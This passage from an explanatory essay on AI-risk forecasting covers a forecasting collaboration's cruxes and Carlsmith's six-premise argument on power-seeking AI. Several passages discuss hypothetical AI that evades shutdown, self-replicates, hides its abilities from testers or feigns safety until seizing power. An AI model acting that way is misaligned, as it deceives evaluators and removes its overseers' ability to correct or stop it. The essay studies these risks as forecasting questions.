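To put figures like 0.0045 in context, the study compared each VOI with the highest possible one. The best conceivable question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Someone at 20% expects the answer to move them to 100% with probability 0.2 and to 0% with probability 0.8, for a VOI of 0.2 × log(1 ÷ 0.2) + 0.8 × log(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.217. The self-copying question therefore provides 2.08% of the maximum. Moving to 28% or 15.7% leaves nearly all of the uncertainty in place. Even so, the question would have been among the concerned group's best.

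Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. The raw scores don't quite reflect this, since the second move still has almost nine times the KL divergence of the first. Dividing each score by the maximum possible from its starting point reverses the order, so these percentages are a better guide than the raw scores for comparing skeptics with the concerned.

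### Why a skeptic can't expect to move far

If someone's probabilities are consistent, their current forecast equals the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of their forecast ever rising to 1% or higher. A 20% chance of rising to 1%, for example, would contribute 20% × 1% = 0.2% to the average, which is twice the current forecast. A 10% chance would contribute the full 0.1%, so the forecast would have to fall to zero in every other case.

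The limit is much looser for the concerned group. Someone who forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe could coherently see up to a 77% chance that their forecast will someday fall to 2.5% or below, if they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe.

Skeptics aren't necessarily being stubborn when they expect any one question to have little effect on their forecasts. But if a skeptic thinks they will probably become more worried, they should be more worried already. One participant, who started at 0.000001%, said on a call during the study that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", raised it tenfold, and later raised it tenfold again.

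### What if a model could copy itself and evade shutdown?

The strongest crux for bringing the two sides together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that state-of-the-art models could devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The evidence had to come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulated them.

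The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance. If it happened, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Nine of the 11 skeptics would become more worried, and the other two would not change their forecasts. One skeptic, with the alias Kim, would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying AI that hides while it pursues a secret goal. Kim still thought extinction unlikely, partly because people would have other AI systems to defend them. Kim's increase was unusually large. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe the skeptics' median update as a smaller one, from 0.1% to 0.25%.

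The skeptics' forecast would change little if METR reported no such abilities by 2030. Someone with exactly their median views sees a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a 1% chance that METR reports these abilities by then, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. By Bayes' rule, this person must think that even if a catastrophe were coming, METR would have only a 10% chance of reporting the abilities by 2030. The absence of such a report would therefore lower their forecast only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

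The concerned group gave a median chance of 25% that METR would find the abilities. If it did, eight members would raise their risk forecasts, mainly because dangerous AI would seem closer, and three would lower theirs. The group's median risk forecast would be 25%, the same as at the start of the study, even though five members would go up by between 5 and 20 percentage points and one, with the alias Ume, would drop from 60% to 3%.

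Ume reasoned that a misaligned model clever enough to evade shutdown would be unlikely to let its testers find out, so a model that openly demonstrated these abilities would probably be aligned. Other members of the group thought that such a finding would show that evaluations were working, or that it would provoke governments to act. These points are reasonable, but they mean that a result many people would find alarming could make some of the most worried participants less worried.

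Participants also disagreed about what it would take for METR to reach this conclusion. Blake, a skeptic, put the probability at 15% but said it would be far lower for models doing these things unprompted in the real world. Another skeptic suspected that safety organizations have an incentive to announce that a model has technically passed. Zoe, from the concerned group, thought evading deactivation would be hard because copies running on rented cloud computers leave logs that people can trace. The wording allows for such disagreement because evading deactivation could mean keeping spare copies with several cloud providers or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

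### Would the answer bring two people together?

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. The study measured the disagreement *D* between forecasts *a* and *b* by adding the KL divergence in both directions. For a yes-or-no question, this simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = KL[*a* ‖ *b*] + KL[*b* ‖ *a*] = (*a* − *b*) × [log(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) − log(*b* ÷ (1 − *b*))]

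VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

VOD = *D* now − [*w* × *D* if C happens + (1 − *w*) × *D* if C doesn't happen]

The two people may disagree about how likely C is, so the weight *w* is a compromise: the geometric mean of their odds on C, converted back to a probability. A positive VOD indicates a convergent crux, and a negative VOD indicates a divergent crux.

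Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what share of the disagreement the METR question would remove in each of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
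| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which gives a weight of 22.17%. Their expected disagreement is then 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466, which is 5.35% less than the current 0.493.

The study also gives this result in percentage points, as an expected gap of 21.48 points instead of 22.7. That figure comes from taking 5.35% off 22.7, but the 5.35% reduction was calculated on the log scale. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6%. The log-scale reduction is larger because it also reflects relative odds. If METR finds nothing, the ratio of Yael's odds of catastrophe to Blake's falls from about 148 to about 122.

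On either scale, Blake and Yael's forecasts would converge only if METR did not find the abilities. A positive finding would hardly move Blake and would make Yael more worried, so they would end up further apart. Other pairs would come closer after a positive finding, but both groups thought it unlikely, so it contributes less to the expected result. The METR question narrows the disagreement mainly because several more years without such a finding would reassure the concerned group.

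Even this modest convergence depends on weighting the two outcomes by the compromise probability of the finding. Expected disagreement shrinks by almost 10% with Blake's 15%, but barely changes with Yael's own 31.5%, where the two outcomes balance. Like any coherent forecaster, Yael expects no net change in their own forecast, so Yael will move closer to Blake on average only if the finding is less likely than Yael thinks.

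Flint, a skeptic, and Riley, from the concerned group, are a clearer example. Flint gave the alarming finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. Because their predictions differ so much, resolving the METR question would remove about 23% of their disagreement by 2030, far more than for Blake and Yael.

The METR question, in its quick or careful version, was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next most common, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without permission, was strongest for only seven. By median VOD, the best crux after METR's was whether the computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI would drop a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone whose forecast would change saw such a drop as a bad sign, since it would suggest that AI had found ways to improve itself. But the median pair's disagreement would shrink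 by only about 1.4%.

### Each side would listen to its own experts

Skeptics and the concerned group would learn the most from different questions. For both groups, though, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

The skeptics' top question was whether the tournament's superforecasters, surveyed again in 2030, would give a median probability of at least 5% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, up from 0.38% in 2022. The answer would give the median skeptic 1.15% of the maximum value of information (VOI) and the median concerned participant 0.43%. The concerned group's top question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe had halved. That answer would give the median concerned participant 2.43% of the maximum VOI and the median skeptic none.

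Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were just planning to follow their friends. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. That makes sense, but we still don't know what the evidence would be. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, so their best crux was largely about whether something would change the minds of people like them.

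Below the top questions, the skeptics cared most about lethal technology and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Their second-ranked question was whether a panel of leading superforecasters would become at least 90% confident that a technology that could kill everyone will exist by 2100. This fits their view that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group's other top questions were about war between major powers, the METR finding, and whether anyone would find a theoretical solution to alignment.

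The table gives each group's median forecast of the chance that an event will happen by 2030, and of the chance of catastrophe if it does. Not everyone answered every quick question, so small differences from the starting medians of 0.1% and 25% may only reflect who answered.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: forecast if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: forecast if it happens |
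|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
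| A theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| A language model that provably never describes violence | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 8% |
| An enforced international pause of six months or more | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
| Corporate AI investment at 25% or less of its 2021 level | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |

The study calls an event a red flag if it would greatly raise a forecast and a green flag if it would greatly lower it, even if the event is unlikely. The skeptics' red flags would show AI doing harm, or becoming able to do harm, in ways they didn't expect to see by 2030. Two escalating disasters would raise their median forecast more than any other event, to 1.3%. But the question of whether these disasters would happen had little value of information for the skeptics, because they thought them so unlikely. Their main green flags were signs that AI progress was slowing, which would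 make dangerous AI before 2100 even less likely.

The concerned group's biggest green flag was a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2% and leave the skeptics' median at 0.1%. The concerned group sees the danger as coming mainly from an unsolved technical problem, so a solution removes most of it, but it matters much less to someone who already doubts that the problem would lead to catastrophe. Some skeptics may also not have trusted the verdict, because experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted.

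On the question about violent language, several concerned participants cared less about the violence than about the requirement that "robust theoretical reasoning" show the model would never describe it. Meeting that standard would take a much better understanding of how language models work.

### When good news widens the gap

Whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates was the strongest divergent crux. In the median pair, Riley's forecast was 30% and that of Claire, a skeptic, was 0.0000001%. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance, and would lower the forecast to 15% if it happened or raise it to about 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would not change forecast either way.

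Their compromise probability is about 4.8%, so the bad news for Riley gets most of the weight. The log measure of disagreement is expected to grow by 10.33%. As with Blake and Yael, the study applies that percentage to the gap in points and gets 33.1 points, while averaging directly gives about 32.9.

Riley doesn't expect to become more worried, because at Riley's own 20% probability the good and bad outcomes balance. The expected gap between the two still widens because Claire gives a lower probability to the news that would reassure Riley. In the METR question, by contrast, the concerned side expects bad news that the skeptics doubt. Riley's pattern also appears in the flash question about whether the United States would adopt at least four of 12 AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The concerned group's median was 65% and the skeptics' was 15%, and adoption would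 have somewhat reassured the concerned participants. This was the second-strongest divergent crux among the questions resolving by 2030.

Most of the skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts. Gus, one of the skeptics, said that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that any update would depend on why they changed their minds. This is fair, but it leaves the two groups without an authority they both trust. A consensus among these researchers that reassured the concerned group could make the skeptics' position look stronger to outsiders without giving the skeptics a new reason to hold it.

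### Events that would teach almost nobody anything

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median member of both groups:

- US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.
- AI systems working alone write five review articles in reasonably good journals and five top-ten apps.
- At least four peer-reviewed studies show AI models in different domains pursuing convergent sub-goals.
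- At least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek self-preservation and resources.
- Democrats and Republicans differ at least twofold in how many see AI as a top priority.
- The US government requires testing of AI systems before release.

A zero means that the person's forecast would be the same whether or not the event happened, though the event could still be possible and important. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, has an example from another question, on AI-assisted cyberattacks. A skeptic named Eve gave the attacks a 15% chance and put the chance of catastrophe at 3% with or without them.

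More than half of the participants in each group saw little connection between 4% growth and AI risk. Some noted that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, so such growth could happen without AI.

Instrumental convergence is a more surprising entry on this list, since both sides treated it as central to the argument for catastrophe. The concerned group gave the four peer-reviewed examples a 65% chance and the skeptics 14%, but the median person in either group would not have changed their forecast. Ume said such examples are not very difficult to produce. Wesley, another concerned participant, said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was almost meaningless. Laboratory demonstrations of this kind may therefore be too easy to produce and too hard to interpret to change most people's forecasts. The METR question had more effect, probably because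 it was about abilities that could make a real system hard to stop. It set a stricter standard, although it left the evaluators to decide what counted as effective.

Many advances in AI capability weren't strong cruxes either. Learning whether AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or solve a famous mathematical problem, had no informational value for the median skeptic and less than 0.5% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. Both groups already expected AI to become very capable by 2100, so evidence of progress would not have settled their disagreement.

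### Would explosive growth be good or bad news?

For the question with the latest deadline, participants forecast whether, by 2070, the world economy would produce more than 115% of its previous record in a single year. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%. The skeptics' forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%. This was by far the concerned group's most informative question, at 8.93% of the maximum VOI.

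Yet participants disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. Ten of the 22 (five of the concerned and five skeptics) would become more worried about catastrophe, eight (six of the concerned and two skeptics) would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts.

Vincent, a concerned participant, would put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with explosive growth and 13.9% without it. Vincent argued that AI useful enough to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to end the world. Stella, also concerned, would put the chance at 1% with explosive growth and 19.8% without it. The definition of explosive growth excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so for Stella, such growth would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. A later catastrophe would then require a more powerful system to overcome both the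 existing methods of control and any help the earlier AI gave people.

Both arguments make sense, and they suggest that much of the debate about whether AI will cause an economic explosion addresses the wrong question. Vincent and Stella could see the same boom, agree that AI had caused it, and change their forecasts in opposite directions. Learning whether AI had caused an economic explosion would typically widen the disagreement between a skeptic and a concerned participant by about 5%.

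### How much weight can these numbers bear?

No single near-term crux explained much of the disagreement between the two groups. Individual participants did have cruxes, but these differed from person to person. When Rosenberg and colleagues took the question with the highest value of information (VOI) for each person, the median share of the maximum VOI was 5.29% for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. For a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, a question at the concerned group's median might involve an event with a 20% chance of happening, which would lower their forecast to about 6% if it happened and raise it to about 30% if it didn't.

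The skeptics might also learn more from the METR question than they expected. Its raw value of information (VOI) to the median skeptic was only 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, but this becomes about 120 times larger if we keep the skeptics' planned updates and use the concerned group's higher probabilities for a positive finding. The skeptics' low expectations therefore came partly from their confidence that METR would find nothing, and not only from how they would interpret a positive finding. The calculation doesn't show that such a finding is likely.

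Most of the forecasts took ten minutes, and one case shows how unstable such quick answers can be. In the flash version of the question about two escalating AI disasters, the concerned group's median forecast if the disasters happened was 37%. In the version that took about an hour, the median was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. The disasters went from being one of the group's worst red flags to a reassuring sign, perhaps because disasters that humanity survived might prompt a serious response.

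The calculated fourth probability could also be wrong, since participants never stated it directly and a small error in P(C) or P(U|C) changes it. Of 647 sets of forecasts, the organizers dropped six that implied a negative probability and seven that implied exactly 0% or 100%. Losing 2% of the data matters little overall, but four of the 13 dropped sets came from the question about superforecasters changing their minds, the skeptics' top crux.

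The rankings are fragile because the groups are so small. Rosenberg and colleagues checked them by repeatedly drawing random groups of 11 participants, in which the same person could appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

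People may also fail to predict their own reactions. The concerned group often expected to change their forecasts little if governments adopted particular AI policies, but three of its members lowered their forecasts during the study because of official and public reactions to AI. Two people can also imagine quite different events when they read the same question. Asked about an AI that resists shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically counts. They would seem to interpret the evidence differently, but might react the same way to the actual event.

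Finally, nobody forecast what would happen if several of these events occurred together, and the separate forecasts don't settle this. A skeptic who would move to 1% after the METR finding, and to 1% after an AI swayed an election, might move much further after both, or might not if both were signs of the same underlying ability.

In a companion study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) came closer to addressing this problem by asking experts to build simplified networks of linked forecasting questions about AI risk. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), an online series where anyone can answer some of the resulting questions. The series pairs each of four near-term indicators with the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100,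 but it still considers the indicators one at a time.

The blog post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another approach, in which one person writes down the structure of their reasoning and another fills in their own probabilities. That would show whether the two disagree about the probabilities or about which steps matter.

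## What happens when forecasters rate an argument for catastrophe step by step?

The 2023 collaboration asked for a single probability of catastrophe and then looked for events that would change it. Forecasters can also locate a disagreement by splitting the argument for catastrophe into steps and estimating how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's 2021 report from Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Worried alignment researchers, skeptical philosophers and a group of superforecasters have given their own probabilities for its steps.

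### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these "APS systems", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument is that by 2070:

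1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once released than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to release (40%).
4. Some released systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
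5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so one can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

An existential catastrophe here is roughly an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. This definition is broader than the one used in the 2023 collaboration, so the 5% estimate is not directly comparable with the collaboration's 0.1% and 25%.

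Carlsmith was least sure about the third premise. A system might get released by pretending to be safe, but only if it cares about what happens after release and nobody catches it. Testing should also reveal many problems. But developers may knowingly risk releasing a very profitable system, especially if a competitor is about to release one. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from everyone being disempowered.

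These numbers were rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even the central estimate varied with mood between 1% and 10%. The product is also a lower bound, because AI could take power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

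By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. Hickman (2024), in *How Not To Predict The Future*, quotes the explanation from a later blog post. A 5% risk overall, with a 65% chance that APS systems arrive, means a risk of only about 8% once they exist. Carlsmith did not expect to feel 92% sure of being fine when faced with a machine that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion. The explanation mentions no new observation, only that Carlsmith didn't believe what the six numbers implied about this situation.

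### How superforecasters rated the same premises

In 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment began collecting superforecasters' views of the report. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over and recommended a $231,000 contract for the work.

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first wrote reviews and gave probabilities alone. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the final medians. The table also shows the running product, the chance that a premise and all those before it are true.

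| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

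On the first three premises, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. Their medians imply a 42% chance that APS systems arrive, people want to build them, and safe ones are much harder to make, which is twice Carlsmith's figure. With the fourth premise included, the two estimates are close, and both imply at least a 10% chance that misaligned AI will do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070.

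Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about whether such damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith thought this was 40% likely, and the superforecasters thought it was 5% likely. Replacing the superforecasters' estimates with Carlsmith's for only the last two premises raises the product of all their estimates from 0.2% to 4%. This fits the 2023 collaboration's finding that skeptics expected very capable AI this century but still expected people to stay in charge.

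The disagreement over the sixth premise is different because it is partly about ethics. Someone might think that AI systems that took over would use the future well, or that people should have handed over power anyway. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on this question than on the others. The sixth premise accounts for a factor of about 2.4 in the gap, compared with 8 for the fifth.

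### Would people correct their mistakes in time?

The fifth premise depends heavily on how people would respond to a first disaster. Carlsmith thought that serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and humanity has so far avoided cloning people. But correction takes time, and there may not be much time if AI is speeding up its own development. Some systems might also behave well for years after release, until seizing power was worth the risk.

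Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about AI, was much more pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) argued that governments had not stopped risky research on pathogens even after a pandemic, though that research has few defenders and dubious benefits, while AI has enormous companies behind it. Soares also thought a large but survivable AI disaster was unlikely, because it would take an AI strong enough to do great harm but too weak to wipe out humanity.

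Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but replied that an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke research bans, and perhaps threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to change people's minds, but didn't expect one to happen. The superforecasters' median of 5% means that most of them expected correction, but it doesn't show why. This premise is the hardest of the first five to check, since no AI system has yet come near either outcome.

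### The superforecasters' direct estimate

The superforecasters also gave an overall probability that all six premises were true. The median was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for the individual premises. This gap does not prove that splitting the argument into steps lowered their estimates.

The earlier round makes that doubtful. When the superforecasters worked alone in 2022, their medians for the six premises were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%. Their median overall estimate was 0.3%, below the product rather than above it. A forecaster who gives the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the next, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's view.

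It is better to compare each person's overall estimate with the product of that person's own answers. Eighteen of the 21 gave numbers precise enough for this. For about 13 of them, the two figures are nearly the same, which suggests that they just multiplied. A few gave a different overall figure. One AI expert's answers multiply to 0.4%, but this person put the overall risk at 15%. Another forecaster's answers multiply to 16%, but the overall estimate was 12%. Good Judgment's survey asked whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating directly, but we can't tell from most people's overall figures, because they don't seem to be separate estimates.

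On a separate question, which assumed that AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a higher median chance, 6%, of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it. Dividing their 1% estimate for 2070 by the 80% chance they gave APS systems implies about a 1.3% chance of catastrophe if those systems exist. Much of the difference may come from the extra 130 years. AGI and APS systems also differ, and the group gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the two definitions allow for a gap but wondered whether they justify one that large.

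Carlsmith became a little more skeptical after seeing the results. Carlsmith did not find the written reviews very persuasive and had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried about AI. Still, higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made Carlsmith more worried, so their lower estimates had to reduce that worry somewhat. The size of the reduction depends on how surprising the estimates were, and Carlsmith had probably expected them.

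### How small differences compound

Multiplying probabilities can turn small disagreements about each premise into a large disagreement about the overall risk. A reader who finds Carlsmith slightly too pessimistic throughout might lower each premise's probability by a fifth, to 52%, 64%, 32%, 52%, 32% and 76%. The overall risk would then fall from 5.1% to about 1.3%, because 0.8 multiplied by itself six times is about 0.26. Another reader who raises each probability by a fifth, stopping at 100% for the last one, gets 13.5%. The two overall estimates differ by a factor of ten, even though the readers' disagreement on any single step might seem too small to argue about.

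The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is concentrated in a few steps and partly cancels out. The most extreme pair among the report's other reviewers also disagree mainly on a few steps. Thorstad's answers multiply to 0.00002%, and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, to 44%. The ratio is about two million, and most of it comes from two premises. On whether safe systems would be much harder to build, Thorstad gave 0.1% and Kokotajlo 75%. On permanent loss of power, they gave 0.5% and 95%. They gave almost the same answer to the first premise, which concerns the timing of AI, so debating timing would do little to narrow the gap.

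### Does splitting an argument push the estimate down?

The first of two opposite worries about a long chain of steps is the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story often feels more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. A six-step account of catastrophe may persuade people because each step leads naturally to the next, and multiplying the steps' probabilities is a good way to counter this effect. Carlsmith shared some of this worry, describing the whole picture as "a very specific way things could go". In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things it requires.

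The second worry is that splitting an argument into steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver put the chance at 2%, close to the 1.6% chance that six coin flips all land heads. Trump won, though one such miss proves little, since things with a 2% chance do happen. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver was probably judging the later stages with the beliefs he held in August. By the time Trump reached those stages, anyone who had thought the campaign hopeless would have had good reason to reconsider.

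Correct probabilities for later stages can therefore look overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that in late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implies something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Forecasters who have learned to distrust their own confidence may be reluctant to give such high numbers at each stage, and when they multiply their lower numbers together, they end up very confident that the outcome won't happen.

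A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that our institutions are fragile and an 80% chance that they are robust. A disaster requires six steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if institutions are fragile and a 40% chance if they are robust, whatever happens at the other steps. The overall chance of any single step is therefore 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). But each step that happens is evidence that institutions are fragile, which makes the next step more likely.

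| Step | Chance taken alone | Chance if all earlier steps happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

The right answer is 11% (0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11). Someone who multiplies six separate 50% estimates gets 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of seven. Someone who judges the story by how plausible each step sounds, given the ones before, might average the right-hand column and say 70%. Both worries are therefore justified here. Multiplying the numbers in the right-hand column works, but the hard part is imagining how one's view of the world would change as each step happened.

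Carlsmith's report uses the right kind of probability, that of each premise given the earlier ones. The later probabilities needn't be higher, because later steps can be harder than earlier ones. Carlsmith also thinks that some of the steps are nearly independent. For example, how hard it is to align AI is little evidence about when it will arrive. But he accepts that weak institutions or a very sudden jump in AI's abilities would make several of the later premises more likely together.

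Soares suspected that the 5% mostly came from the format. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about every premise will tend to end up near 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, and 5% is in between. Soares then estimated the probabilities for a three-premise version and got 77%, compared with 69% for all six premises. The drop is in the direction Soares predicted, but it is small and the numbers were off the cuff. Carlsmith's three-premise version also comes to about 5%, but this is a poor test because Carlsmith chose its numbers to be consistent with the longer version.

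The format doesn't force everyone to the same answer, as Thorstad and Kokotajlo show, but it could still lower each person's estimate. Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, while his six answers imply 44%. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reported that he rated the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later revised to about 4%. His closeness to Carlsmith could mean that two informed people agree about the risk, or that answering the same six questions led them both to similar estimates.

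### Who has to supply the chain?

Carlsmith also restated the argument as six ways for humanity to be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this is the same breakdown, since humanity is still safe if any one of the six premises fails, and that a real test would list what *survival* requires. As an illustration, he gave three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent (60%). Multiplying these gives humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070.

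Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three hold. This is a strong answer, because even a modest chance of surviving that way changes the result. If we survive whenever all three hold, and half the time when they don't, the chance of survival is 61%. Soares's list leaves out some routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith doubted that the routes missing from his six premises could account for more than half of the risk, since nearly any story of AI takeover involves strong incentives and a hard alignment problem.

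In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raised the related objection that the report focuses on how we might avoid a catastrophe, when it should focus on how we could reach a state in which one is very unlikely. The difference matters when a danger persists, because people who have contained one rogue system still have to contain the next, which may come from a less careful developer. Lifland estimated the probability of the report's scenario at 30%.

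*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely. If someone slightly overestimates each of a dozen unlikely routes, the errors can add up to a large overestimate. Hickman made this mistake in September 2022 when forecasting whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Xi could die, retire, lose a power struggle or take a new title, and it was easy to think of more ways he might leave. After combining them, Hickman gave Xi a 72% chance of staying, while the crowd on the same forecasting platform gave him 94%, and Xi stayed.

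Hickman has also tried two breakdowns of AI risk. Hickman's answers to Carlsmith's six premises came to 16.1%. A colleague, Jonathan Mann, had suggested asking instead whether AI would have the motive, means and opportunity to cause doom, and whether all three would come together in one place. Hickman's answers to those questions came to 1.7%. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly ten, which is larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament.

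Hickman recommends trying several breakdowns, averaging them with more weight on the sensible ones, and then relying on intuition. It may be more useful to look for contradictions between them first. Using Mann's questions, Hickman gave a 10% chance that AI would have the means to cause doom. Using Carlsmith's, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe was 16.1%. If we read both as plain probabilities about the same kind of disaster, they can't both be right, because an AI can't cause a catastrophe without the means to do so. Comparing the two results shows Hickman which belief to reconsider, a mistake that averaging would hide.

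## How much should untested theory count against the historical record?

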